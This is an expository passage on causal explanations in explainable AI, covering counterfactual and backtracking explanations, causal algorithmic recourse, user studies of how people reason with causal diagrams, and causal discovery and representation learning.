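Wachter and colleagues knew that they were ignoring causal relations between features, and gave reasons. One use of their explanations is to help people find errors in their data, and if a clerk mistypes someone's salary, that person's savings don't change. They also thought that companies would find it extremely difficult to build accurate causal models and explain them to the public.

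These reasons support using the method to understand or contest a decision, but not to change a future result. For example, in one of Wachter and colleagues' explanations, a woman's diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. A doctor choosing a treatment would need to know whether lowering insulin prevents diabetes, and whether it matters how it is lowered. Wachter and colleagues accept that an accurate causal model might be useful for such a choice.

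### Changing the background conditions

We can also read "if your salary had been 36" in a way that makes (36, 12) a possible world. If mechanisms and background conditions determine everything, the present could have been different only if at least one of them had been different. An intervention changes a mechanism and keeps the background conditions, whereas a *backtracking* counterfactual changes the background conditions and keeps every mechanism. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) formalises this second kind for structural causal models.

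On this reading, (36, 12) describes someone with a salary of 36 and a personal constant of 3 instead of 4.5, since 0.25 × 36 + 3 = 12, and no mechanism has to change. But many other background conditions would also have led to approval, so we need a way to choose between them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use a *backtracking conditional*, a probability distribution over alternative background conditions given the actual ones. It would normally favour alternatives close to what actually happened.

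For the loan, suppose this distribution is normal and centred on the applicant's actual circumstances, with standard deviations of 4 for salary and 3 for the personal constant. (Nothing else in the example affects salary, so we can treat it as a background condition.) Closer alternatives are then more probable, where the distance is

$$D = \left(\frac{\text{salary}-30}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{c-4.5}{3}\right)^2$$

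| Alternative in which she gets the loan | Salary | Savings | c | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The counterfactual explanation | 36 | 12 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Only her salary is different | 34 | 13 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Only her personal constant is different | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Both are different | 32 | 14 | 6 | 0.5 |

No alternative that leads to approval has a smaller D than the last row. If the bank had approved the loan, the most likely reason would have been that she earned a little more and was also a better saver. Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for XAI. They note that Wachter and colleagues' method neither intervenes nor backtracks, because it holds the other features fixed.

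Backtracking requires less causal knowledge than intervention. Suppose two variables are always equal, because the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both copy a common background condition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that these three models give identical backtracking answers. This is useful when nobody knows the direction of the arrows, but it also means we can't use the answers to decide which variable to change. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that giving advice requires interventions, and recommend backtracking for understanding, contesting or diagnosing a decision.

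The answer depends heavily on the backtracking conditional, which someone has to choose. If we assume that the personal constant could hardly have been different, the nearest alternative moves towards a salary of 34 and savings of 13, the same result as intervening. If we assume this about salary instead, it moves towards 30 and 15. The explanation may also be useless to the applicant, because a higher personal constant might mean that she had inherited money, which is not something she can bring about.

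### Advice that allows for side effects

Researchers use the term *algorithmic recourse* for the actions through which a person can reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi and colleagues replace the search for the nearest input with a search for the cheapest action:

$$A^* \in \arg\min_{A}\ \mathrm{cost}(A;x) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x_A) \neq h(x)$$

h is the model's decision, A is a set of interventions the person could carry out, and x_A contains the features she would have afterwards. We compute x_A as a causal counterfactual, so it includes the side effects of her actions. In the invented loan example, if she can change only her salary, the smallest raise that changes the decision brings it to 34.

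Karimi and colleagues prove two results about advice taken from counterfactual explanations. First, if a person changes only the features that differ in the explanation, she can in general be sure of reaching the input it describes only if those features don't affect any others. Second, the action that takes the least effort never takes more effort than an action taken from the explanation, if the latter is feasible and works. This is almost true by definition, because the search for the least effort already includes the explanation's action.

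Ignoring side effects can also lead to advice that fails. In one of their examples, a counterfactual explanation might advise rice farmers to plant on higher ground, but 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1 °C, so the predicted yield may not improve. The loan applicant could have the same problem. If the job that pays 36 is in an expensive city and her savings fall to 11, her score is 36 + 22 = 58, and the bank refuses her again.

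Karimi and colleagues tried their method on a German dataset of credit applications, using gender, age, credit amount and repayment period. They assumed a causal graph for these variables and fitted linear mechanisms to the data. One applicant was a 32-year-old man who asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risk. The nearest counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort.

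For 50 rejected applicants, the actions based on counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than those chosen by the causal method when the bank's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. A theorem already guaranteed that the causal method couldn't do worse, so the experiment measures only the size of its advantage, and only within the fitted causal model. Nobody followed the advice and applied again, so the figures depend on whether that causal model is right.

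If the causal model is wrong, the advice with the lower salary target can fail. A salary of 34 is enough only if the applicant saves a quarter of her extra pay. If she saves none of it, her score is 34 + 24 = 58, which is too low. The salary of 36 in the counterfactual explanation would work whatever share she saves, as long as her savings don't fall.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the full causal model. It also reports a method that succeeds with high probability when only the causal graph is known. In the loan example, the graph would show that salary affects savings, and data on other people would show how much they typically save. The applicant might then aim for a salary a little above 34 to allow for the uncertainty.

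The form of the action also matters. Karimi and colleagues point out that people often add to a variable without disabling its usual mechanism. For example, the applicant could borrow 3 from her family and keep saving as before. Her savings would rise to 15 and the bank would approve the loan. But she would owe her family 3, and would probably be no more likely to repay the bank.

### Getting the loan and repaying it

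Some authors say that explaining a loan model also explains the world, because the model decides who gets a loan. Tull and colleagues think this is only partly right. The model's relation between inputs and decision is correct by definition, but the model may not match how the features affect each other or what makes people repay.

| Question | Causal knowledge needed |
|---|---|
| Would the software approve a form with 36 in the salary field? | The bank's formula |
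| Would she get the loan if she earned 34? | The formula, and how salary affects savings |
| Would she repay the loan? | What causes people to repay |

They illustrate the last difference with an example adapted from Freiesleben, in which a bank's model considers how many pets an applicant has. A rejected applicant learns that she would have got the loan with two pets and a salary £5,000 higher. The model might use pets because people with settled lives are more likely both to have them and to repay their debts. Buying two rabbits would then bring her closer to approval without making her more likely to repay.

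Karimi and colleagues' method doesn't prevent this, because it is still designed to change the decision. If rabbits are the easiest way to do that, the method will recommend rabbits, even with a perfect causal model of the applicant's features.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a favourable decision, from *improvement*, a favourable change in the actual outcome that the model predicts. Its example is a hospital that uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. Someone who takes cough drops may hide their symptoms and get in, but will be just as infectious, whereas getting vaccinated would lower their risk of having Covid.

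Their method includes the real outcome Y in the causal model, with Y = 1 for a good outcome such as repaying the loan. It looks for the cheapest action a that makes this outcome sufficiently probable:

$$P(Y_{\text{after}} = 1 \mid \mathrm{do}(a),\, x_{\text{before}}) \ge \gamma$$

Here x_before is what we know about the person before she acts, and she chooses the probability γ. Only causes of Y can change Y, so the search can leave out pets.

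Calculating this probability for a particular person requires a structural causal model. If we know only the causal graph, and there are no hidden common causes, we can estimate the effect for people who resemble that person in the features that the action doesn't change. For example, vaccination doesn't change a visitor's postcode, so we could use data on people with the same postcode. We couldn't select people by their symptoms, because vaccination may change those. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes the graph-based version as less accurate because it relies on average effects.

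Someone who has really improved might still not get a favourable decision. An ordinary model uses only her new features, while the individual calculation also used her old ones. König and colleagues propose a second model that uses both when she reapplies. They report that their method led to both improvement and acceptance on artificial and partly artificial data if the causal knowledge was correct, and that existing methods did not.

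Advice also lasts longer if following it improves an applicant's chance of repaying. Suppose 80 out of 100 applicants with pets repay their loans, compared with 50 out of 100 without pets, and the bank lends only to groups in which at least 75% repay. It lends to pet owners and advises everyone else to get a pet. If they all do, but getting a pet doesn't change who repays, 130 of the 200 pet owners repay, or 65%. Once the bank retrains its model, it refuses everyone, including the people who followed its advice and those who already had pets.

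The bank could promise to approve applicants who follow its advice, but König and colleagues object that this would commit it to decisions it knows are wrong. Without such a promise, applicants might waste their effort. Advice that makes people more likely to repay avoids the problem, since any accurate model should detect the change. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) treats advice and retraining as a single process. It uses a structural causal model to represent the effects of people's actions, and provides algorithms that provably converge on advice that takes retraining into account.

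An alternative is to remove pets from the model. König and colleagues reply that features people can manipulate are sometimes highly predictive, so leaving them out may make the model less accurate. They also think manipulation may be justified if the model's task is morally questionable.

An applicant who wants to contest the decision needs to know that pets counted in it, because the bank may have no good reason for using them. Improvement-focused advice would leave the pets out. König and colleagues therefore distinguish explanations for contesting a decision, which have to be faithful to the model, from recourse advice, which has to be faithful to the process in the world.

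### How much causal knowledge does advice need?

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) calls an explanation *action-guiding* if it explains what output would result from performing an action. He argues that such explanations require a causal model of the target system, the part of the world the machine-learning model is about.

In one example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30% of income, and people with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan. A machine-learning model could correctly learn this from past applications, but it would be absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box.

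Advice that names real causes can also fail. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000, which gives a total of 250,000. If the bank tells her only that her income and deposit are sufficient, she may think she can spend 20,000 of her savings. Her total would then fall to 150,000, and the bank would refuse the loan. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to specify both which values are sufficient and which variables people must leave alone.

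Many methods avoid the need for a causal model by assuming that no input affects another. Under this assumption, the correct salary in the earlier loan example would be 36. Beckers points out that the assumption rarely holds, and shows that it makes several quite different causal notions indistinguishable. His own definitions assume perfect knowledge of a deterministic causal model, which he acknowledges is notoriously hard to obtain.

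Freiesleben's condition, which Tull and colleagues quote, is less demanding. We can move from explaining a model to explaining the process it describes if both the model and our translation of inputs preserve the essential structure of that process. In the loan example, the bank's formula is correct and only the translation is wrong. A pay rise of 4 changes the inputs from (30, 12) to (34, 13), not (34, 12). With the correct inputs, the formula gives the right decision.

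The question determines which structure is essential. If an insurer only wants to know how many people like the woman in the stroke example will have a stroke, the 15% prediction already answers a world-type question. Advice requires more, as the smoking model shows. Suppose we train three predictors of lung cancer on unlimited survey data. Each has different inputs and gives exactly the right probabilities given those inputs. We then change "smoker" to "non-smoker", leave any other inputs alone, and average the change in output over the population. For the predictor that includes tar, assume that smoking causes cancer only through tar and that the overall cancer rates are the same.

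| Inputs to the predictor | Average change in its output | Real effect of everyone not smoking instead of everyone smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking | −0.18 | −0.075 |
| Smoking, background condition | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| Smoking, background condition, tar | 0 | −0.075 |

Only the predictor with two inputs, smoking and the background condition, gives the real effect of smoking. The predictor that uses smoking alone mixes that effect with the effect of the background condition. The predictor with tar as a third input gives no effect, because smoking causes cancer through tar, and we held tar fixed when we changed smoking. This last predictor has the most information about each person, so choosing the most accurate predictor could lead to the worst advice.

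We can't tell from the three predictors' outputs which inputs to use. To choose them, we need the causal graph but not the mechanisms, since the predictor can learn the probabilities from the survey. Beckers is therefore right that advice needs causal knowledge from outside the machine-learning model, but a complete causal model isn't always necessary.

Sometimes the data collection method makes the graph unnecessary. If the data came from a randomised trial, a predictor with smoking as its only input would give the real effect. It would have the same form as the predictor in the first row, but explanations of its output would also hold in the world. They would still describe averages, not what would have happened to a particular patient.

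## Do causal explanations help people understand?

We need tests with readers to find out whether Tull and colleagues' label "model-type" stops people from treating an explanation as advice. The same is true of a broader assumption behind much of XAI, that people understand a model best in causal terms. Researchers have seldom tested such assumptions. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, cite a review of almost 120 papers on counterfactual explanations, of which fewer than 20% tested how well users understood the explanations.

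### What people want from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on how people explain things to each other. He criticized XAI researchers for relying mostly on their own intuitions about good explanations, although experts on a model are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

He found that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the *foil*. The slippery-floor model shows why the foil matters. If someone asks why the floor is more slippery in autumn than in spring, the answer is 1 mm of extra rain. The sprinkler is irrelevant because it is off in both seasons. If they ask why autumn is worse than summer, the answer has to mention the sprinkler, which makes up for 2 mm of the 2.5 mm difference in rain. Running the model for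 autumn alone wouldn't answer either question.

People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence their choice. An explanation is usually part of a conversation, so it depends on what the explainer thinks the listener already believes.

Miller's remaining finding supports causal models most strongly. Explanations that refer to causes are more effective than those that refer to probabilities, and a statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy people unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself. For example, if a doctor says only that 26% of smokers develop lung cancer, her patient may still want to know why.

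*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories can handle those that are. The paper still recommends contrastive explanations to XAI researchers, partly because they are easier to produce than a complete account of a model.

Miller's findings support explanations that mention causes, but they also suggest that people don't want to see the whole causal model. People may also be satisfied with an explanation and still be unable to predict what the AI model will do next.

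### Do people reason like a causal Bayesian network?

To understand a causal diagram, a reader has to draw the right conclusions from it, including from its missing arrows. Psychologists test this by showing people a small causal structure and asking them to estimate probabilities. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* describes one such test, in which one cause has two effects. The correct answers imply that the cause is present half the time, and that each effect occurs with probability 0.8 if the cause is present and 0.2 if it is absent.

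The smoking model uses the same probabilities, so we can restate the task using the twins who share a background condition but are otherwise independent.

| What we know | What we estimate | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| They have the condition, and the other twin smokes | This twin smokes | 0.80 |
| They have the condition | This twin smokes | 0.80 |
| They have the condition, and the other twin doesn't smoke | This twin smokes | 0.80 |
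| Both twins smoke | They have the condition | 0.94 |
| One twin smokes | They have the condition | 0.80 |
| One twin smokes and the other doesn't | They have the condition | 0.50 |

For the fourth answer, the probability that the twins have the condition and both smoke is 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32, and the probability that they don't have it and both smoke is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. If both smoke, the probability that they have the condition is therefore 0.32/(0.32 + 0.02), or about 0.94.

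The first three answers are equal because of the causal Markov condition. Once we know about the shared cause, the other twin's behaviour gives us no further information. People often think it does, an error psychologists call a *Markov violation*. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found it among adults in five experiments. They tended to reason by association, sometimes after careful thought. *Beyond Markov* compared two accounts of the error in an experiment. People's answers fitted a preference for situations in which everything is present or everything is absent better than they fitted the idea that information leaks through a variable whose value is already known.

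A later theory, from *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (Rehder, 2025), attributes such errors to limited mental resources. Its model of human reasoning, the *mutation sampler*, gives correct answers when it has enough resources and makes systematic errors when it has too few. This is compatible with the finding about careful thought, since people can think carefully and still lack the capacity to work out the answer.

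People also have trouble reasoning about two causes of one effect. Ignoring the seasons, suppose it rains on half of all days, the sprinkler independently runs on half, and either is enough to wet the ground. If the ground is wet, the probability that it rained is 2/3. If we then learn that the sprinkler was on, the probability falls back to 1/2, because the sprinkler already accounts for the water. This is called explaining away. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, note that people lower their estimates in such cases, but by less than the causal structure implies. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists a third common error, conservative inferences, in which people's estimates move less than the evidence justifies.

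Some Markov violations may be reasonable. Real twins influence each other, and a participant who takes this into account is rejecting the graph rather than misusing it. Practice might reduce these violations. *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* points out that researchers had rarely let people observe the variables case by case before testing them, though doing so should make accurate reasoning easier. But *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports that people commit Markov violations however they learn about the network.

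Psychologists disagree about what these errors reveal. Sloman and Lagnado (2015), in *Causality in Thought*, consider causal Bayesian networks the best standard for how people should reason, but an incomplete description of how they do. Khemlani, Barbey and Johnson-Laird (2014), in *Causal reasoning with mental models*, propose that "A causes B" means that B occurs given A, and "A enables B" means that B is possible given A. On their account, the core meaning of a causal claim isn't probabilistic. A mechanism that gives smokers with the condition a 30% chance of cancer would fit "enables" better than "causes".

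These errors matter for XAI because they affect what people learn from a missing arrow. In the model with tar, smoking makes no further difference to cancer once we know the amount of tar and the background condition. A reader who commits a Markov violation will think it does, even with the correct graph in front of her. Fritz and Klingler's test, which cuts the wires of known variables and checks what remains connected, might help her see the mistake, but it would take an experiment to find out.

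### Causal diagrams and everyday decisions

In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) tested whether the kind of causal information that algorithms extract from data helps people make everyday choices. In their first experiment, 1,718 people advised Jane, a new student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends or watching less TV. The researchers counted the healthy diet as the correct answer because it was the most direct cause of weight change.

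Some participants saw only the question, others also read a text about the causes of weight, and the rest saw the same information as a causal graph with plus and minus signs on its arrows. Of those who saw only the question, 88.8% chose diet, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the graph. People who said the graph had helped them were no more accurate than people who found it unhelpful.

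Zheng and colleagues suspected that the diagram interfered with what people already knew about weight, so they asked 582 people a question about managing type 2 diabetes, which most of them had never done. Among people without the disease, the diagram raised the share of correct answers from 69.9% to 86.6%. Among people with the disease, 61.5% were right without the diagram and 50% with it, but these groups had only 13 and 10 members, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

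A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and also measured their confidence. The diabetes figures cover only people without experience of the disease.

| Question | Information | Correct | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | None | 89.1% | 82.6% |
| Weight | Diagram | 77.4% | 69.5% |
| Diabetes | None | 66.9% | 41.7% |
| Diabetes | Diagram | 86.6% | 68.8% |

The fourth experiment doesn't fit well with the simple conclusion that causal diagrams help novices and hinder people with experience. On a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, with no clear difference between people who had made such investment choices and people who hadn't. On a new question about preventing diabetes, it made no difference to people without experience of the disease. The evidence that diagrams help novices with real decisions therefore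 comes from one question, which Zheng and colleagues asked in two experiments.

The participants could read diagrams. When the questions were about invented systems, such as a conveyor belt with coloured switches, 81% of the answers based on a diagram were correct.

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, investigated why causal information can make people less accurate on familiar topics. They asked 337 people four questions about health and finance, each with no extra information, a causal text or a causal diagram, and had them write down their reasoning. Accuracy was 61.6% without extra information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram.

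Without extra information, people who mentioned prior knowledge or personal experience did better than others. With a diagram, mentioning prior knowledge or experience no longer predicted a correct answer, and people who said they had relied only on the information provided did better. With text, people whose beliefs partly matched the information did worse. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in reconciling what people already know with the information they are given. This is plausible, but the study was exploratory. People also chose what to rely on, so the comparison doesn't show that relying on the diagram alone made them more accurate.

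"Accuracy" in these studies means agreement with the answer the researchers chose. One participant recommended exercise because "we're overmedicating people". This is at least partly a difference in values, though a researcher may count it as an error.

The diagrams also left out the mechanisms, which are half of a causal model. In Jane's case, 14.5% of people who saw the diagram recommended the weekend walk, compared with 9.1% of those who saw only the question. A plus or minus sign can show the direction of an action's effect, but not how much half an hour a week achieves. Including the mechanisms would provide this information, but would also give people more to read.

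Kleinberg and colleagues describe earlier research in which showing people only the relevant causal paths improved their decisions, while adding more information made their decisions worse. Highlighting the relevant paths within a complex model worked about as well as removing the others. These results agree with Miller's finding that people explain events by selecting a few causes.

### Explaining an AI's decisions in a sentence

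Celar and Byrne compared causal and counterfactual explanations of AI decisions. Their causal explanations were sentences with "because", such as "Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach", and didn't come from a causal model. The matching counterfactual explanation is that he would have been over the limit if he had drunk on an empty stomach.

In the first experiment, 177 people saw 16 decisions by an app. For some, it judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. For others, it judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The underlying cases were the same, but the chemical version used unfamiliar technical labels. Each decision came with an explanation, which participants rated for helpfulness. They then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases without explanations.

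People rated the counterfactual explanations as more helpful than the "because" sentences, but didn't predict any more accurately with them. Average accuracy was 66% for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, compared with 50% for guessing. Anyone who had only asked users what they thought of the explanations would have concluded that the counterfactuals were better.

A second experiment, with 173 new participants, changed the final task. People imagined that each new case described them and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical, instead of predicting the app's decisions. This time counterfactual explanations led to more accurate decisions, although the effect was small. The difference in helpfulness ratings was no longer statistically significant.

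The advantage also depended on the outcome. When the app had judged something safe, people learned more from a counterfactual explanation, and when it had judged something unsafe, they learned more from a "because" sentence. In both cases, people learned more from the explanation that mentioned the bad outcome. Celar and Byrne suggest that danger holds people's attention, which would mean that the benefit comes less from counterfactual thinking than from the mention of danger.

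They then repeated both experiments with an app that got every decision wrong and gave explanations to match. In the familiar alcohol cases, people's predictions matched the app's decisions only 42% of the time, and their own decisions matched 43% of the time, but they remained more confident than people judging chemicals. Their knowledge of alcohol helped them reject the app's wrong answers, but it also made them worse at predicting those answers, because they expected the app to be right even after seeing it get 16 cases wrong.

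These experiments don't establish how much either kind of explanation helps, because no participant saw the app's decisions without one. They also score participants' own decisions by whether they match the app's. This is a reasonable standard if the app is correct, but matching its decisions doesn't prove that a participant understood how it worked.

### From the model to beliefs about the world

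The applicant who buys two rabbits to get a loan has mistaken a fact about a model for a fact about the world. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether explanations lead people to make this mistake.

Ninety-three people were asked to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some could plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree, and some were more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse. Others, such as owning an office plant, seemed irrelevant. One group heard nothing about AI. Another was told that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group was told the same and also received a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted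 at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

Participants rated each factor from 0 to 100 on whether they would expect people with it to earn more, and on whether they would recommend it to Tom as a way to increase his salary. The first question is about prediction and the second is about causes.

People who received explanations gave stronger recommendations than either of the other groups. Their expectations did not differ significantly from those of people who saw only the prediction, so the explanations seem to have changed what people thought Tom should do, but not how well they thought the factors predicted salary. The explanations made no significant difference for education and employment sector, which people already regarded as causes.

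The overall effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn considered the experiment too small to measure it well. They repeated it with 271 people and found the same pattern. This time, about half of each group also read a note saying that a factor correlated with a higher salary doesn't necessarily cause one. For the two groups that heard about the AI system, the note also said that AI systems learn correlations. For people who received explanations, it added that the explanations were about correlations too.

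The note weakened their recommendations to about the level of people who had seen only the AI's prediction. It didn't significantly change any other group's answers. This is the best evidence so far for labels like "model-type", but it may overstate their effect. Participants saw the note on its own page and again before the questions, whereas a bank customer might see it once in small print. In the second experiment, people who had seen only the prediction gave stronger recommendations than people who had heard nothing about AI, so the note may not remove all of the AI's influence.

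Tešić and Hahn also invented the system and its explanations, and every explanation implied that the factor would raise the predicted salary. They expect the effect to be at least as strong in less familiar domains, where people have fewer prior beliefs that could weaken it, but they tested only salaries.

### From a readable model to an explanation

Rudin's claim that interpretable models provide their own explanations is about faithfulness, and none of these experiments is evidence against it. But a faithful explanation may not help the person reading it. Even with a diagram of the whole model, someone still has to choose a foil (the alternative to compare the outcome with), select the relevant causes, and take account of what the particular reader already believes.

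A causal model makes that work easier. Once somebody asks why the floor is more slippery in autumn than in summer, we can use the model to find the answer, and use diagram surgery to show how much the rain and the sprinkler each contribute. An interpretable causal model is therefore better described as a reliable source of explanations than as an explanation. Tull and colleagues' defence of very large models also looks weaker, because extra information can lead people to worse decisions even if the extra parts leave the existing ones as meaningful as before.

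None of these experiments used string diagrams or showed people a causal graph of an AI model. Zheng, Kleinberg and their colleagues used graphs about health and money, while Celar and Byrne, like Tešić and Hahn, explained AI decisions in sentences. The participants were members of the public recruited online. Checking one mechanism in a hospital model is a different task from choosing advice for Jane, and a nurse might do it well.

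Researchers could test this directly by giving one group a model's causal diagram with its mechanisms, a second group only the path relevant to their question, and a third group only the model's outputs. All participants would then predict the model's output for new inputs and after interventions on its internal variables. The researchers would have to record how helpful participants found the material separately from how well they predicted. They should also ask what participants believe about the world afterwards.

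Tešić and Hahn's participants treated an explanation of a predictive model as information about what raises salaries, which was a mistake because the model had only learned correlations. With a causal model whose arrows represented the real causes of salary, the same habit would have led them to better advice. But people who recommend office plants as a way to raise salaries because of an AI system's explanation are unlikely to notice when the arrows in a causal diagram point the wrong way.

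## Can causal structure be learned or built into machine-learning models?

In the examples so far, people supplied the variables and graph of each causal model, and often the mechanisms too. There are three ways to get a causal model for a new problem. An expert can draw the graph, leaving only the mechanisms to fit to data. An algorithm can infer the graph from data on known variables (*causal discovery*). Or a network can try to learn the variables too, from raw measurements such as pixels (*causal representation learning*). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that learning a whole structural causal model is difficult without extensive supervision or domain knowledge.

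### Modules that match the world

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues argue in *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) that if the world consists of mechanisms that play the same roles in many settings, a model should have modules that correspond to those mechanisms. This aim is behind much of the work in this area.

One promised benefit of causal structure is that parts of a model can be reused. Suppose we move the smoking model to a country where a telephone helpline has persuaded half of all smokers to quit. Only the smoking mechanism has changed, so we can keep five of the model's seven numbers. The correct probability that a cancer patient smokes falls from 76% to 44%. A network trained only to predict whether a cancer patient smokes would have no separate smoking mechanism to replace, so it would need new data on cancer patients to correct its predictions.

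Causal structure could also make models more robust. Schölkopf and colleagues suggest that a credit score would be harder to game if it used only causes of repayment, such as current debt, and left out features like address. Lorenz and Tull also list explainability and fairness among the hoped-for gains. If a model's mechanisms matched those in the world, people could also use an explanation of the model as advice on how to change an outcome.

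These were mostly arguments rather than measurements. Schölkopf and colleagues "speculate" that modular models should be relatively robust. They also have in mind a fairly loose match between a model's modules and the mechanisms in the world. For example, our visual system may handle changes in lighting separately from everything else, using a mechanism that has nothing in common with the physics of sun and clouds. A module like this could make a model more robust even if we could not learn how the weather works by studying it.

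### What data reveal about a graph

Causal discovery algorithms look for patterns in the data that only some graphs can explain. In the wet-ground example, rain and the sprinkler are independent until we learn that the ground is wet. If there are no hidden common causes, the only graph with two arrows that produces this pattern has both arrows pointing to the wet ground.

The twins who share a background condition produce a different pattern. Their smoking habits are correlated, but become independent once we know whether they have the condition. This fits a graph in which the condition affects both twins, but it fits equally well if either twin's smoking causes the condition, which then makes the other twin smoke. Graphs that imply the same independences form a *Markov equivalence class*, and we can't tell from the independences alone which graph in the class is right.

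The smoking model with tar shows what this means in practice. Suppose a survey measures all four variables, and an algorithm correctly finds all the independences. Three graphs remain:

| Arrows that all three graphs share | Arrows that differ |
|---|---|
| Tar → cancer, condition → cancer | Condition → smoking → tar |
| Tar → cancer, condition → cancer | Condition ← smoking → tar |
| Tar → cancer, condition → cancer | Condition ← smoking ← tar |

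The algorithm can therefore establish that tar causes cancer, but not whether smoking causes tar or tar causes smoking. More survey data wouldn't settle the remaining questions, but a little expert knowledge can. Anybody who knows where the tar comes from can rule out the last graph, and if the condition is genetic, smoking can't have caused it.

Even this depends on assumptions, usually including *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data comes from a missing path and not from effects that cancel out. In the earlier case of a sprinkler that always tops up the rain to 3 mm, an algorithm would miss both paths from the season to the wet ground. Stronger assumptions, such as linear mechanisms with non-Gaussian noise, can narrow the class further. Even then, as Lorenz and Tull describe, discovery recovers causal structure only as far as the data and the assumptions allow.

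### Data from more than one place

Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations often requires interventions or data from several *environments*, meaning the circumstances in which data arise. In the helpline example, three causal structures fit the original survey of smoking and cancer exactly, but they give different predictions for a second survey taken after half of all smokers have quit.

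| Causal structure | Cancer rate before | Cancer rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes cancer, no common cause | 17% | 12.5% |
| Cancer causes smoking | 17% | 17% |
| Smoking causes cancer, and a background condition affects both | 17% | 14.75% |

This comparison works because we know what changed. Suppose instead that we have surveys from two countries and don't know why they differ. In the first country, 50% of people smoke and 17% have cancer. In the second, 25% smoke and 12.5% have cancer. If smoking causes cancer and the two have no common cause, a difference in the smoking mechanism alone can explain these figures. If cancer causes smoking, both mechanisms must differ, because the countries differ both in their cancer rates and in the share of cancer patients who smoke (76% and 52%).

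Schölkopf and colleagues would favour the first explanation. Their *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes to only a few causal mechanisms. This is a reasonable assumption when comparing one country before and after a new policy, but a riskier one when comparing two countries with different diets, air quality and hospitals.

### Neural networks on an expert's graph

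If an expert has already drawn the graph, a neural network can replace each probability table. This is useful for mechanisms with many causes, where the table might need a million rows. *Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* (2020) proposes a general method of this kind.

The networks make the mechanisms more flexible, but they don't add causal knowledge. The limits of the causal hierarchy apply to a neural network structured as a causal model just as they do to a table. The survey that recorded only smoking and cancer wasn't enough to determine the effect of smoking, even with the right graph. Putting a network in each box doesn't change that, and neither would a larger network or more data of the same kind.

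*Causal Inference with Deep Causal Graphs* also stresses that any explanation is only as valid as the graph supplied, and warns that people could deliberately use a wrong graph to hide a biased algorithm. For instance, a lender might leave out an arrow and present the resulting explanation as proof that its decisions are fair.

A language model might be able to stand in for the expert. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tests a related skill, using 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets from published research and textbooks. For each question, a system has to choose a strategy for estimating the effect, name the treatment, outcome and control variables, and calculate the answer. The language model tested chose the right general strategy in 81% of cases, but got the full specification right in only 38%.

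The details the benchmark tests matter even though it doesn't require a graph. Controlling for the wrong variables can make the answer worse, as with the three cancer predictors.

### Learning the variables

Experts and discovery algorithms both need a set of variables to start from. A photograph contains millions of pixel values, but a causal model in which one pixel causes another isn't useful. Causal representation learning assumes that a few hidden causal variables produced the picture and tries to recover them.

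A simple example shows why pictures alone aren't enough. Suppose two independent variables determine each photograph, the brightness of a lamp Z₁ and the angle of the camera Z₂, and both follow a standard normal distribution. We can define two other variables:

$$U = \frac{Z_1 + Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad V = \frac{Z_1 - Z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

U and V are also independent standard normal variables. Any program that draws the photographs from brightness and angle could be rewritten to draw the same photographs, with the same frequencies, from U and V. A network trained only on the photographs therefore has no basis for recovering brightness and angle rather than these two meaningless mixtures.

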